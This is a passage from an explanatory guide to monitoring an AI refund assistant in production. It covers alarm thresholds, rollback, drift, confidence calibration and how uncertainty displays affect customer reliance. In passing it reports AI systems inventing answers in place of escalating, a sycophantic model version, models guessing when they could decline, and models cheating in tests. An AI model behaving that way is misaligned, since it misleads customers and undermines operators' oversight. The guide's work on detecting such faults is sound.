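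Automatic evals can cover all 10,000 answers. The model judge from the earlier example, which accepts 280 of the 500 wrong answers and rejects 70 right ones, counts 290 failures on a normal day. If the true error rate rose to 8% and the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at the same rates as before, it would count about 420. Chance typically moves the count by only about 17, so the team would notice the rise even though the judge greatly underestimates the error rate. But a judge that has the old returns page would accept every promise of 90 days, however many answers it graded.

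The team can also run its fixed eval set on the live system every night. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score suggests that the model, the prompt or the documents have changed. The set does not cover questions that customers have recently started asking.

Corrections and complaints, such as thumbs-down clicks, repeated questions and employees' edits, can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In a workshop that Rao and colleagues report on, one participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The number of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, though a sudden increase deserves attention. Complaints also arrive late. A customer who wrongly believes the return deadline is 90 days has no reason to complain until the retailer refuses the return.

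The escalation rate, the share of cases that the assistant passes to a person, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. It may rise because customers are asking harder questions or because the order database is down. It may fall because the assistant has improved or because it has begun to invent answers to questions it used to pass on. A team that treats every fall as a saving could overlook a bot that invents answers, as Cursor's did. Grading some of the answers in which the assistant could have escalated but didn't would help to show why the rate fell.

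Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the surroundings that alters how the feature behaves. tianpan.co's *What 'Done' Means for AI-Powered Features* adds that users' expectations can change as well, so that an assistant that pleased them in spring may disappoint them in autumn without having got worse. Changes in what customers ask about are easier to measure. A common measure is the population stability index:

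PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is the share of questions on topic *i* in a reference period, and *a*ᵢ is the share now. Suppose returns fall from 60% of questions to 45%, gift cards rise from 10% to 25%, and deliveries stay at 30%. The index is then about 0.18. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as small and above 0.25 as large. The team might respond by adding gift-card questions to its eval set. The index would not have detected the kettle fault, which came from a change in the policy rather than in the questions. It may also rise sharply every December when nothing is wrong.

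All these signals depend on the data arriving. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns on its blog that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting. To tell which, the retailer can compare the number of traces with the number of answers its website has shown.

### What is known about current practice

In a report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, Rao and colleagues distinguish six aspects to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government.

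Participants often had basic problems. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others described scattered logs, a lack of reliable correct answers for comparison, and no agreed normal level or threshold. They also asked how often to re-evaluate a system and what to do after finding an anomaly. Some mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get, which may explain why uptime gets so much attention.

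The report counts how often each subject came up, which reflects what people wanted to discuss, not how many teams monitor their AI systems. Only one of the 143 items in the 2020 survey's definitions of done concerned monitoring, but a team may monitor its software without listing that there. We therefore know more about the problems Rao and colleagues describe than about how common they are. Because there are no agreed thresholds, the retailer has to calculate its own.

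### Setting the alarm

Suppose employees grade 200 random answers a day and the usual error rate is 5%. They will find an average of 10 errors a day, but chance alone will produce 7 or 13 fairly often. If the alarm goes off at 17 or more errors, chance alone will trigger it on 2.4% of days, based on the binomial distribution.

The daily alarm detects a large rise in the error rate more reliably than a moderate one. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the alarm goes off on more than 99% of days. If it rises to 8%, the alarm goes off on only about 43% of days. After three days at 8%, there is an 82% chance that the alarm has gone off at least once, and the assistant has given about 900 more wrong answers than usual.

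A weekly total helps detect moderate declines. Over seven days employees grade 1,400 answers and normally find about 70 errors. An alarm set at 87 errors would go off by chance about one week in 40. If the error rate rose to 8% for a full week, the alarm would detect it more than 99% of the time. The team can use both alarms, since they rely on the same grades.

A fault that makes every answer wrong for a small group of requests is harder to detect. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 5.8% (5% + 0.8% × 0.95). The daily alarm would go off about one day in 14, compared with one in 40 when nothing is wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain, on average, fewer than two of the 80 affected answers.

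The team therefore needs to split the results by segment, such as topic, language, type of device or model version. Suppose it grades another 200 answers a day, ten from each of 20 segments. If a fault ruins every answer about gift cards, all ten in that segment will be wrong. If the alarm is set at four errors out of ten, there would be a false alarm in at least one segment about one day in 50. At three errors, there would be one about every five days, and employees would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

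Segments help only if they match the fault. If the same 80 ruined answers were in a segment of 500 answers a day, that segment's error rate would be about 20%, and the alarm would go off only about one day in eight. The team should choose segments that reflect how the system works, for example by separating requests that go to different suppliers or search indexes.

### Gradual release and tripwires

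A team can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it gradually, perhaps to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. The team needs to grade roughly 380 of the new version's answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting them takes about four days at 1% of traffic. If errors had risen to 8%, the new version would give about 12 extra wrong answers in that time, compared with 300 a day after a full release. A trial this small can't rule out rare failures, such as a false promise once in a thousand answers.

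A feature switch lets staff turn off part of a system without installing new software. The retailer could have separate switches for payments, each topic and the whole assistant. If the order database fails, the assistant could keep explaining the returns policy while employees handle refunds.

Gothelf's tripwires connect these switches to the alarms. For the refund assistant, they might look like this (all values are illustrative).

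| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without a successful order lookup | 1 | Software suspends all payments immediately |
| Errors in the daily sample | 17 of 200 | A second employee regrades them that day; if they are confirmed, the product manager rolls back |
| Errors in the weekly sample | 87 of 1,400 | The team stops new releases and looks for the cause |
| Errors in one segment | 4 of 10 | Employees take over that topic |
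| Answers without a complete trace | 1% over 15 minutes | The engineer on duty investigates; payments stop if the fault lasts an hour |

The responses differ because a mistake has different consequences in each case. One payment without a lookup is enough to pause payments, because it may be fraud, whereas a needless pause delays some customers' refunds. An automatic rollback at 17 errors would withdraw a healthy version about nine times a year. Having a second employee check the grades first takes a few hours but avoids some of these rollbacks.

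Some decisions can't be made from the metrics alone. If the assistant starts to decline more requests, some colleagues may see better safety and others worse service. tianpan.co argues that without a named owner, such decisions fall to whoever is looking at the dashboard. The owner needs a deputy and the authority to act, including at weekends.

### Rolling back

Rolling back ordinary software often means reinstalling the old code. The refund assistant's earlier version also includes a model, a prompt, a search index and a set of rules, and restoring only some of them creates an untested combination. For example, if the team restores last month's prompt but keeps the new index, the prompt may refer to documents that no longer exist. Restoring the old index could bring back the 90-day deadline.

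Gothelf's advice to rehearse the rollback is sound because such problems are hard to see in a written plan. In a rehearsal, the team sends some live traffic back to the old version and measures how long the switch takes. It then checks in the traces that the answers really come from the old release, that the payment limit still works, and that customers can continue conversations they started on the new version. These conversations need special care because the old version will read any wrong answers the new version left in them.

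The previous version also has to be good enough to return to, unlike the sycophantic one that OpenAI restored in April 2025. The retailer should keep the old version's eval results and have a fallback in case it can't use that version, such as sending all questions to employees. This would be slow with 10,000 questions a day, so the retailer should plan which ones employees will answer first.

A rollback does not recover refunds that the assistant has already paid or correct what customers believe. Someone who has read "90 days" will still rely on it. The response therefore has to include finding the affected customers in the traces, writing to them, and deciding which promises to honour. If the assistant can pay $50 to anyone, a limit on total payments per hour would also reduce the loss before someone reacts. With a limit of $2,000 an hour, a three-hour fault costs at most $6,000 (again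 illustrative).

### Events that reopen the sign-off

The sign-off applies to the version and conditions that the team tested. Repeating every test after every change would be too slow, so the team can agree in advance on how to respond to each kind of event.

| Event | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version, or signs of an unannounced change | The whole eval set, the severe-failure tests and the gradual release |
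| Notice that the supplier will retire the model | The same, well before the date, plus a rehearsal with a new fallback version |
| Prompt edit | The whole eval set |
| New or changed policy | Questions about that policy, and a check that the old page is gone |
| New tool or higher payment limit | Functional and adversarial tests, and the severity ratings |
| New language or group of customers | A separate test for that group |
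| Confirmed tripwire or serious complaint | The register entry, with a new test for the fault |
| Three months without any of these | A review of the results against the pass mark, and the rollback rehearsal |

Some suppliers let customers request a fixed model version, which protects the assistant from most unannounced model changes. tianpan.co points out that this only postpones the problem, because the supplier eventually retires the version and the team must move to another on the supplier's schedule. If the current and previous versions of the assistant use the same model, the retailer loses both on the same day and has no previous version to fall back on.

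tianpan.co recommends storing the eval results together with each prompt or model change, and reviewing the feature's behaviour at least once a quarter. The review covers slow changes that never trigger an alarm. An error rate that rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week would go from 5% to 6.3% in three months, and a team that kept updating its idea of "normal" might never notice. The alarms should therefore use the rate agreed at sign-off as their baseline.

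### A criterion that someone can check

The criterion "the assistant is monitored" is as vague as "the assistant gives good answers". A better one requires the team to introduce known faults into a staging system, a copy that customers can't reach, and time the response. Besides restoring the old returns page, as in the register's detection test, the retailer could make the order lookup return nothing, replace the model with a weaker one, and turn off trace recording. It would then run a day's worth of invented or anonymised questions through the copy.

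The team might agree that the assistant is ready when the right alarm goes off within 15 minutes for faults that software can detect, and within one working day for faults that are detected by grading answers. A colleague who doesn't know which fault the tester chose must then find the cause from the traces within an hour, restore the previous version within 30 minutes, and list the affected customers by the end of the day. These limits are illustrative, but anyone can check whether the team has met them by timing the test.

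The exercise can show which alarms miss which faults. For example, the daily sample would almost certainly miss the old returns page, so the automatic check on document versions has to detect it. One success proves little when detection depends on chance, since an alarm that detects a fault on 43% of days will pass a one-day test 43% of the time. Even if the team detects all ten of ten injected faults, the true detection rate for such faults could be as low as 74%.

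The tester can only inject faults that someone has thought of. To catch other faults, the retailer depends on employees who read answers and customers who complain. It could test the complaint process too, by submitting an invented complaint through the normal contact form and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can switch the assistant off.

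## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Monitoring finds most wrong answers after customers have read them. If the refund assistant could identify the 500 wrong answers among its 10,000 daily answers before sending them, it could pass those questions to an employee or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. No system can do this perfectly, but a team can give each answer a confidence signal, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

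### Where the number comes from

The cheapest signal uses the probabilities that the model computes for each token anyway. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, average them with a formula that makes long and short answers comparable:

confidence = exp((1/*L*) × Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

*L* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given the text before it. Suppose the assistant writes "You can return unused items within 90 days of delivery for a full refund", and each word is one token. If "90" has a probability of 60% and each of the other 13 words has a probability of 99%, the formula gives 96%. The other words raise the score despite the doubt about the key word, "90", so the team might do better to record the probability of the deadline alone.

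Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that suppliers of commercial models often don't reveal token probabilities. Training on human feedback may also make these probabilities a worse guide to accuracy, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that draws on results from older models.

A prompt can instead ask the model to state how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, but the timing matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance when given beforehand, but quite well when given afterwards. For factual recall, asking afterwards brought only modest gains. *How Reliable are Confidence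 Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that asking the model directly worked poorly on long reasoning tasks.

The system can also answer the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. In the version that Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use, a second model checks whether each extra answer contradicts the original:

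confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / extra answers)

If 4 out of 10 extra answers to the question about the kettle are "30 days", the confidence in "90 days" is 60%. The method takes a lot of computation because the system has to write and compare all the extra answers. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used 20 per question in *MetaFaith*, although they say 10 are generally enough. The method also can't detect a mistake that the assistant makes every time. If the search keeps returning the old policy page, all 10 answers will be "90 days" and the confidence will be 100%.

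A separate checker is another model that reads the question, the answer and sometimes the reasoning, and predicts whether the answer is right. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, a checker that read the entire reasoning as one text was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. But like a model judge, a checker won't detect that a page is outdated if it relies on that page too.

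The refund assistant answers from documents, so the quality of the evidence it retrieves can also help show when it is likely to be wrong. The search's relevance scores don't show which version of a page is in force, and in the kettle example the old returns page scored slightly higher than the current one. It would be more useful to check whether the search found any relevant passage, whether that passage is the current version, and whether the best passages agree. In the kettle example the best passages gave different deadlines, so the last check would have flagged the answer even if the model had given no sign of uncertainty.

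### Calibration and separation

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The team sorts graded answers into bands by confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

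ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in band *m*, accₘ is the share of that band's answers that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose the retailer's employees grade 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find that 50 are wrong.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Share right | Average confidence | Contribution to the error |
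|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 700 | 7 | 99% | 97% | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 13 | 93.5% | 82% | 0.2 × 0.115 = 0.023 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 55% | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 |

The calibration error is 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. The assistant's accuracy was higher than its confidence in every confidence band, so it is underconfident.

The AUROC measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't show. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The assistant's AUROC, calculated from the three bands, is about 0.84.

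A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Tao and colleagues compared several signals on factual questions. They converted hedging phrases into numbers using a small model trained to predict how confident a sentence sounds to people. The table shows their results for gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on two question sets. They excluded refusals when calculating the calibration error and counted them as zero confidence when calculating the AUROC.

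| Signal | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | PopQA: calibration error | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases, not requested | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Hedging phrases, requested | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Stated number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Agreement had the lowest calibration error on both sets, but on SimpleQA it was the worst of the four at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, a signal based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71 on SimpleQA and a calibration error of 0.69, so its confidence scores were far too high but still ranked the answers fairly usefully. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same combination for other models. The ranking of signals changes even between two sets of trivia questions, so a retailer can't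 pick one from such a table, but it can run the same comparison on its own graded answers.

### Testing the 70% rule

The Scrum.org post *The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents*, which also proposed the 90% similarity rule, has a criterion that requires the agent to pass the user to human support or give a safe, prepared reply if its confidence falls below a set threshold, such as 70%.

On the 1,000 graded answers, this rule works fairly well. It hands over 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, so it catches 60% of the errors. Of the 900 answers that customers receive, 20 are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.2%, provided employees answer the other 100 correctly. At 10,000 answers a day, the rule causes 1,000 handovers, 700 of them for answers that were already right. These needless handovers make up 7% of all answers, which exceeds the 5% limit in the retailer's failure register.

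Now suppose the supplier updates the model. The assistant still makes the same 50 errors, but it reports 97% confidence for every answer. All 1,000 answers are now in the top band, and 95% of them are right, so the calibration error falls from 0.05 to 0.02. No answer is below 70%, so the rule catches no errors and customers receive all 50.

A team that checked only the calibration error would record an improvement. If the assistant reported 95% instead of 97%, the error would be zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this weakness in the measure. The Brier score, another common measure, would also help little. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer had the average confidence of its band, the score would rise only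 from about 0.045 to 0.048 (lower is better). The AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.5, which would show the problem clearly.

Few updates would degrade the confidence signal this badly, but teams can't assume that a newer model's signal is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

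A team could easily meet the Scrum.org criterion without noticing the problem. A developer might give the code a made-up confidence of 65%, see the case go to an employee, and mark the criterion as met. This shows that the handover code works, which it still would after the update. The post doesn't explain how to compute the confidence or how to check that it means anything.

The threshold itself also needs a reason. Suppose a handover costs *h* and a wrong answer costs *w*. If an answer has a true probability *p* of being right, sending it costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, so a handover is worth its cost when

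*p* < 1 − *h*/*w*

A threshold of 70% therefore makes sense if a wrong answer costs about 3.3 times as much as a handover. If, for example, a handover costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50, the threshold should be 90%, assuming that employees always answer correctly.

This calculation works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, and the original assistant was underconfident. Its 200 answers in the middle band had an average confidence of 82% but were right 93.5% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant would hand these over too. That would cost $1,000 and prevent 13 errors worth $650, so the retailer should have sent the answers instead.

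A team can correct underconfidence without changing the model. Yeh and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve to graded answers:

corrected confidence = σ(*a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

*p* is the original confidence, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the graded answers determine *a* and *b*. The team has to choose the threshold again afterwards. In the example, the answers with an average confidence of 55% would move towards 70%, so a rule that still used 70% would hand over fewer of them and catch fewer errors. Platt scaling also can't repair the updated assistant, because answers with the same original confidence would still have the same confidence after scaling.

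### What "probably" means to a model

Many assistants express doubt in words such as "probably" instead of numbers. A team should know whether the model uses these words consistently before asking how customers interpret them. Liu and Cohan tested this consistency with 13 models on 11 datasets, and asked the models to use at most one such word or phrase per sentence.

For each phrase, they calculated its marker internal confidence, which is the average confidence of the sentences in which the model used it:

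MIC = (1/*S*) × Σⱼ conf(*s*ⱼ)

*S* is the number of sentences that contain the phrase, and conf(*s*ⱼ) is the agreement-based confidence in sentence *j*. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and 10%, 30% and 50% of the extra answers contradict them respectively, the confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The marker internal confidence of "I think" is their average, 0.7.

Liu and Cohan calculated these averages on one part of a dataset and checked how well the averages predicted the confidence behind the same phrases elsewhere. The table gives the average error on the same task and on different tasks. The last column shows how well the phrases kept their order from one task to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

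| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Order of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

GPT-5's phrases were off by an average of 11 percentage points within a task and 26 points across tasks. When it writes "probably", its confidence may be quite different in an answer about deliveries than in one about warranties. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more stable, but probably in part because its phrases hardly differed from one another in confidence, which makes them easy to predict but not very informative.

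The order of the phrases also looks more reliable than it is, because the calculation counted having no hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for Qwen3 1.7B. For most of the models, whether a sentence was hedged was more informative than which hedge it used. The retailer might therefore try handing over any answer that contains a hedge, but a rule that treats "likely" differently from "possibly" would need separate tests for each topic.

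The study measured whether the models agreed with themselves, not whether they were right.

### How often models guess

Confidence is useful only if the system acts on it, for example by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software. The models answer without searching or using other tools. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company's "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

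incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50% (20 of the 40 it didn't get right), although it gave wrong answers to only 20% of all the questions.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The effort setting determines how much the model reasons before it answers.

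| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of the four, although it cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so a team can't infer one kind of honesty from another. A low rate can also come with many unanswered questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and, by calculation, only about 2% incorrectly, so it declined or only partly answered about half of them. Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. A customer who needs an answer may prefer the model that gets more questions right, while a retailer that has to honour a model's false promises may prefer one that declines more often.

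The rate can change a lot when a team switches models or settings. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort instead of 11%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The refund assistant works from the retailer's documents, so none of these figures predicts how often it will guess. The team has to measure that by asking it questions the documents don't answer.

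### Training a model to express doubt

If training rewards only right answers and treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. One remedy is to subtract (*c* − *z*)² from the reward, where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time then gets its lowest average penalty, 0.21, by always stating 70%. If it always states 97%, the average penalty is 0.28. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that trains the confidence a model states both before and after it reasons.

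Other methods train a model to express its uncertainty in words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times and measured how well the answers agreed to estimate its confidence. Another model then added a phrase to each answer to match that confidence, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" for above 90%, and they trained the original model on the results. Creating the data took 15 hours and each training run about two and a half hours on one powerful chip.

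Researchers scored how well a model's wording matched its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The open model OLMo2 13B started at 0.52. Prompting it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and training raised it to 0.78. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions. The share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, which a retailer would have to weigh against the better wording.

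A company that rents its model often can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. Liu and colleagues told models to reflect on their confidence before answering, which improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 61%. They also found that methods designed to align confidence with factual accuracy could worsen this match. But when Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the confidence levels behind different phrases became less distinct. The wording may therefore sound more appropriate to readers without becoming a better basis for automatic rules.

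Alternatively, software can adjust the wording after the model answers. Yeh and colleagues correct the confidence with Platt scaling, look up phrases that people would read as roughly that level of confidence, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the correction. The retailer would need enough graded answers to fit the correction, and would have to refit it after changing the model.

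Most of these methods train a model to match its stated confidence to how consistent its answers are, so an answer based on the wrong returns page can still sound certain.

### A criterion to repeat after every model change

If a team sets its assistant to hand over when its confidence is below, say, 70%, the team also needs to show that this setting catches errors. It can do this by running each new version on, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen customer questions and grading the answers.

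| Measure on 1,000 graded answers | Limit | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the rule hands over | At least 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Right answers that the rule hands over | At most 10% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Wrong answers among those customers receive | At most 3% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Calibration error | At most 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The updated assistant meets the limits on calibration error and needless handovers but fails the other two, so the team would hold the release. A team could leave out the calibration error limit if it doesn't use the confidence as a probability, either to set thresholds or to show to customers.

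The first measure is fairly imprecise because it depends on only 50 wrong answers. The 95% interval for 30 out of 50 runs from 46% to 72%. If the rule must catch at least 50% of errors to pass, one that actually catches 60% would pass about 94% of the time, and one that catches 40% would pass about 10% of the time. The team can't add wrong answers written by hand, as it can when testing a model judge, because it needs the assistant's confidence in its own mistakes. It can collect more of these mistakes by adding questions on topics where the assistant often fails, but it should report those results separately.

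The criterion should also include 100 questions that the retailer's documents don't answer, and require the assistant to refuse or hand over, for example, at least 95 of them. A random sample of customer questions may contain too few of these to show whether the assistant guesses.

The team repeats both tests, along with its existing ones, after a change to the model or the prompt. It also repeats both when it changes the reasoning effort or how it computes confidence, or when the share of handovers suddenly rises or falls. Between changes, employees already grade 200 random answers a day, so five days of grading provide another 1,000 answers for the first test, as long as the system records its confidence in each one and employees also grade the answers it flagged for handover.

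## How should uncertainty be shown to users, and does it help them?

If the refund assistant has a working confidence signal, the team can use it to pass doubtful questions to an employee without the customer seeing it, or to show the customer that the assistant is uncertain. The table lists eight ways to handle uncertainty in the conversation.

| Display | What the customer might see | What it depends on |
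|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This assistant can make mistakes" below every answer | Nothing, because it never changes |
| Percentage | "85% confident" | A calibrated signal |
| Label | "Low confidence" | A sensible threshold |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but I think you have 90 days" | A model that uses such phrases consistently |
| Highlighted passage | The words "90 days" in colour | A signal for single words or claims |
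| Source | The relevant sentence from the returns page, with a link and a date | A search that finds the current page |
| Clarifying question | "Is the kettle unused?" | A question about a fact that is really missing |
| Refusal with a route to a person | "I can't confirm the deadline. A colleague can answer by 5 pm" | An available employee |

Words that express uncertainty are easy to read but vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people express doubt, reports that "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Small changes in wording can also affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a test in which people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". Percentages avoid this vagueness, but they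 can suggest a precision that the system doesn't have.

### Why average trust is the wrong measure

A team could ask customers how much they trust the assistant and treat a higher average as a success. But customers who trust a wrong answer are worse off than those who doubt it. The team should instead measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

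under-reliance = right answers rejected / right answers shown

Suppose 1,000 customers each get one answer, and 50 of the answers are wrong. Without a warning, customers accept 90% of the wrong answers and reject 4% of the right ones. Where a warning appears, they accept only 50% of the wrong answers but reject 30% of the right ones. The team can put the warning on every answer or only on the 100 answers with a confidence below 70%, which include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. An accepted wrong answer costs the retailer $50, and a customer who rejects an answer contacts an employee, which costs $5. (All these figures are illustrative.)

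| Warning | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 50 (90%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | $2,465 |
| On every answer | 25 of 50 (50%) | 285 of 950 (30%) | $2,800 |
| On the 100 doubtful answers | 33 of 50 (66%) | 56 of 950 (6%) | $2,015 |

The warning on every answer prevents the most errors, but it costs more than no warning because so many customers with right answers contact an employee. The selective warning costs the least, as long as the confidence signal is accurate. A trust survey could easily fail to show these differences, since both warnings would probably lower average trust. A display could also leave average trust unchanged while customers accepted ten more right answers and ten fewer wrong ones.

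### Confidence labels and percentages

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied several of these displays through interviews, a survey and an experiment. In March 2025, they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

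A May 2025 survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer. Of the 1,000 respondents, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Those who checked usually searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. For health questions, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure, compared with 59% for everyday information.

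The experiment followed in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

The researchers compared six versions of the screenshot. One had no indicator, and the others had:

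- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

High confidence could appear with a wrong answer, and low confidence with a right one.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the indicator influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. This is a reason to show confidence only if the indicator is reliable.

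The choice of indicator mattered much less. It explained less than half a percent of the variation in ratings, and ratings often didn't differ from those for answers with no indicator. Initial trust was highest with the small label and lowest with the percentage, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The difference was very small, at 0.13 standard deviations. People rated the version with sources and a sentence about confidence highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer, but only 0.14 standard deviations above the bubble.

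The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and no longer found that the type of indicator affected trust or people's overall impression of the chatbot. Trust was now 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Indicators can still be useful, because a customer given a wrong return deadline may not find out for weeks. But the result suggests that a well-designed label won't protect the retailer's reputation once the customer finds out. High confidence may even make things worse, since Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most sharply when a confident answer proved wrong.

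People were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the confidence indicator. They rated the accuracy of these at 3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for the calculation. The researchers suggest that the indicators also had less effect on medical answers, but their analysis of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level. General scepticism protects people from some wrong answers but may also lead them to reject correct ones.

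The experiment can't show how often this happens, because participants only rated a screenshot and didn't have to decide anything. They were also all regular AI users.

### What people accept and reject

Three other experiments recorded people's decisions. In the oldest, from September 2023, 404 people in the US answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search assistant, half of which were wrong. Some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" in one group and "It's unclear, but" in another.

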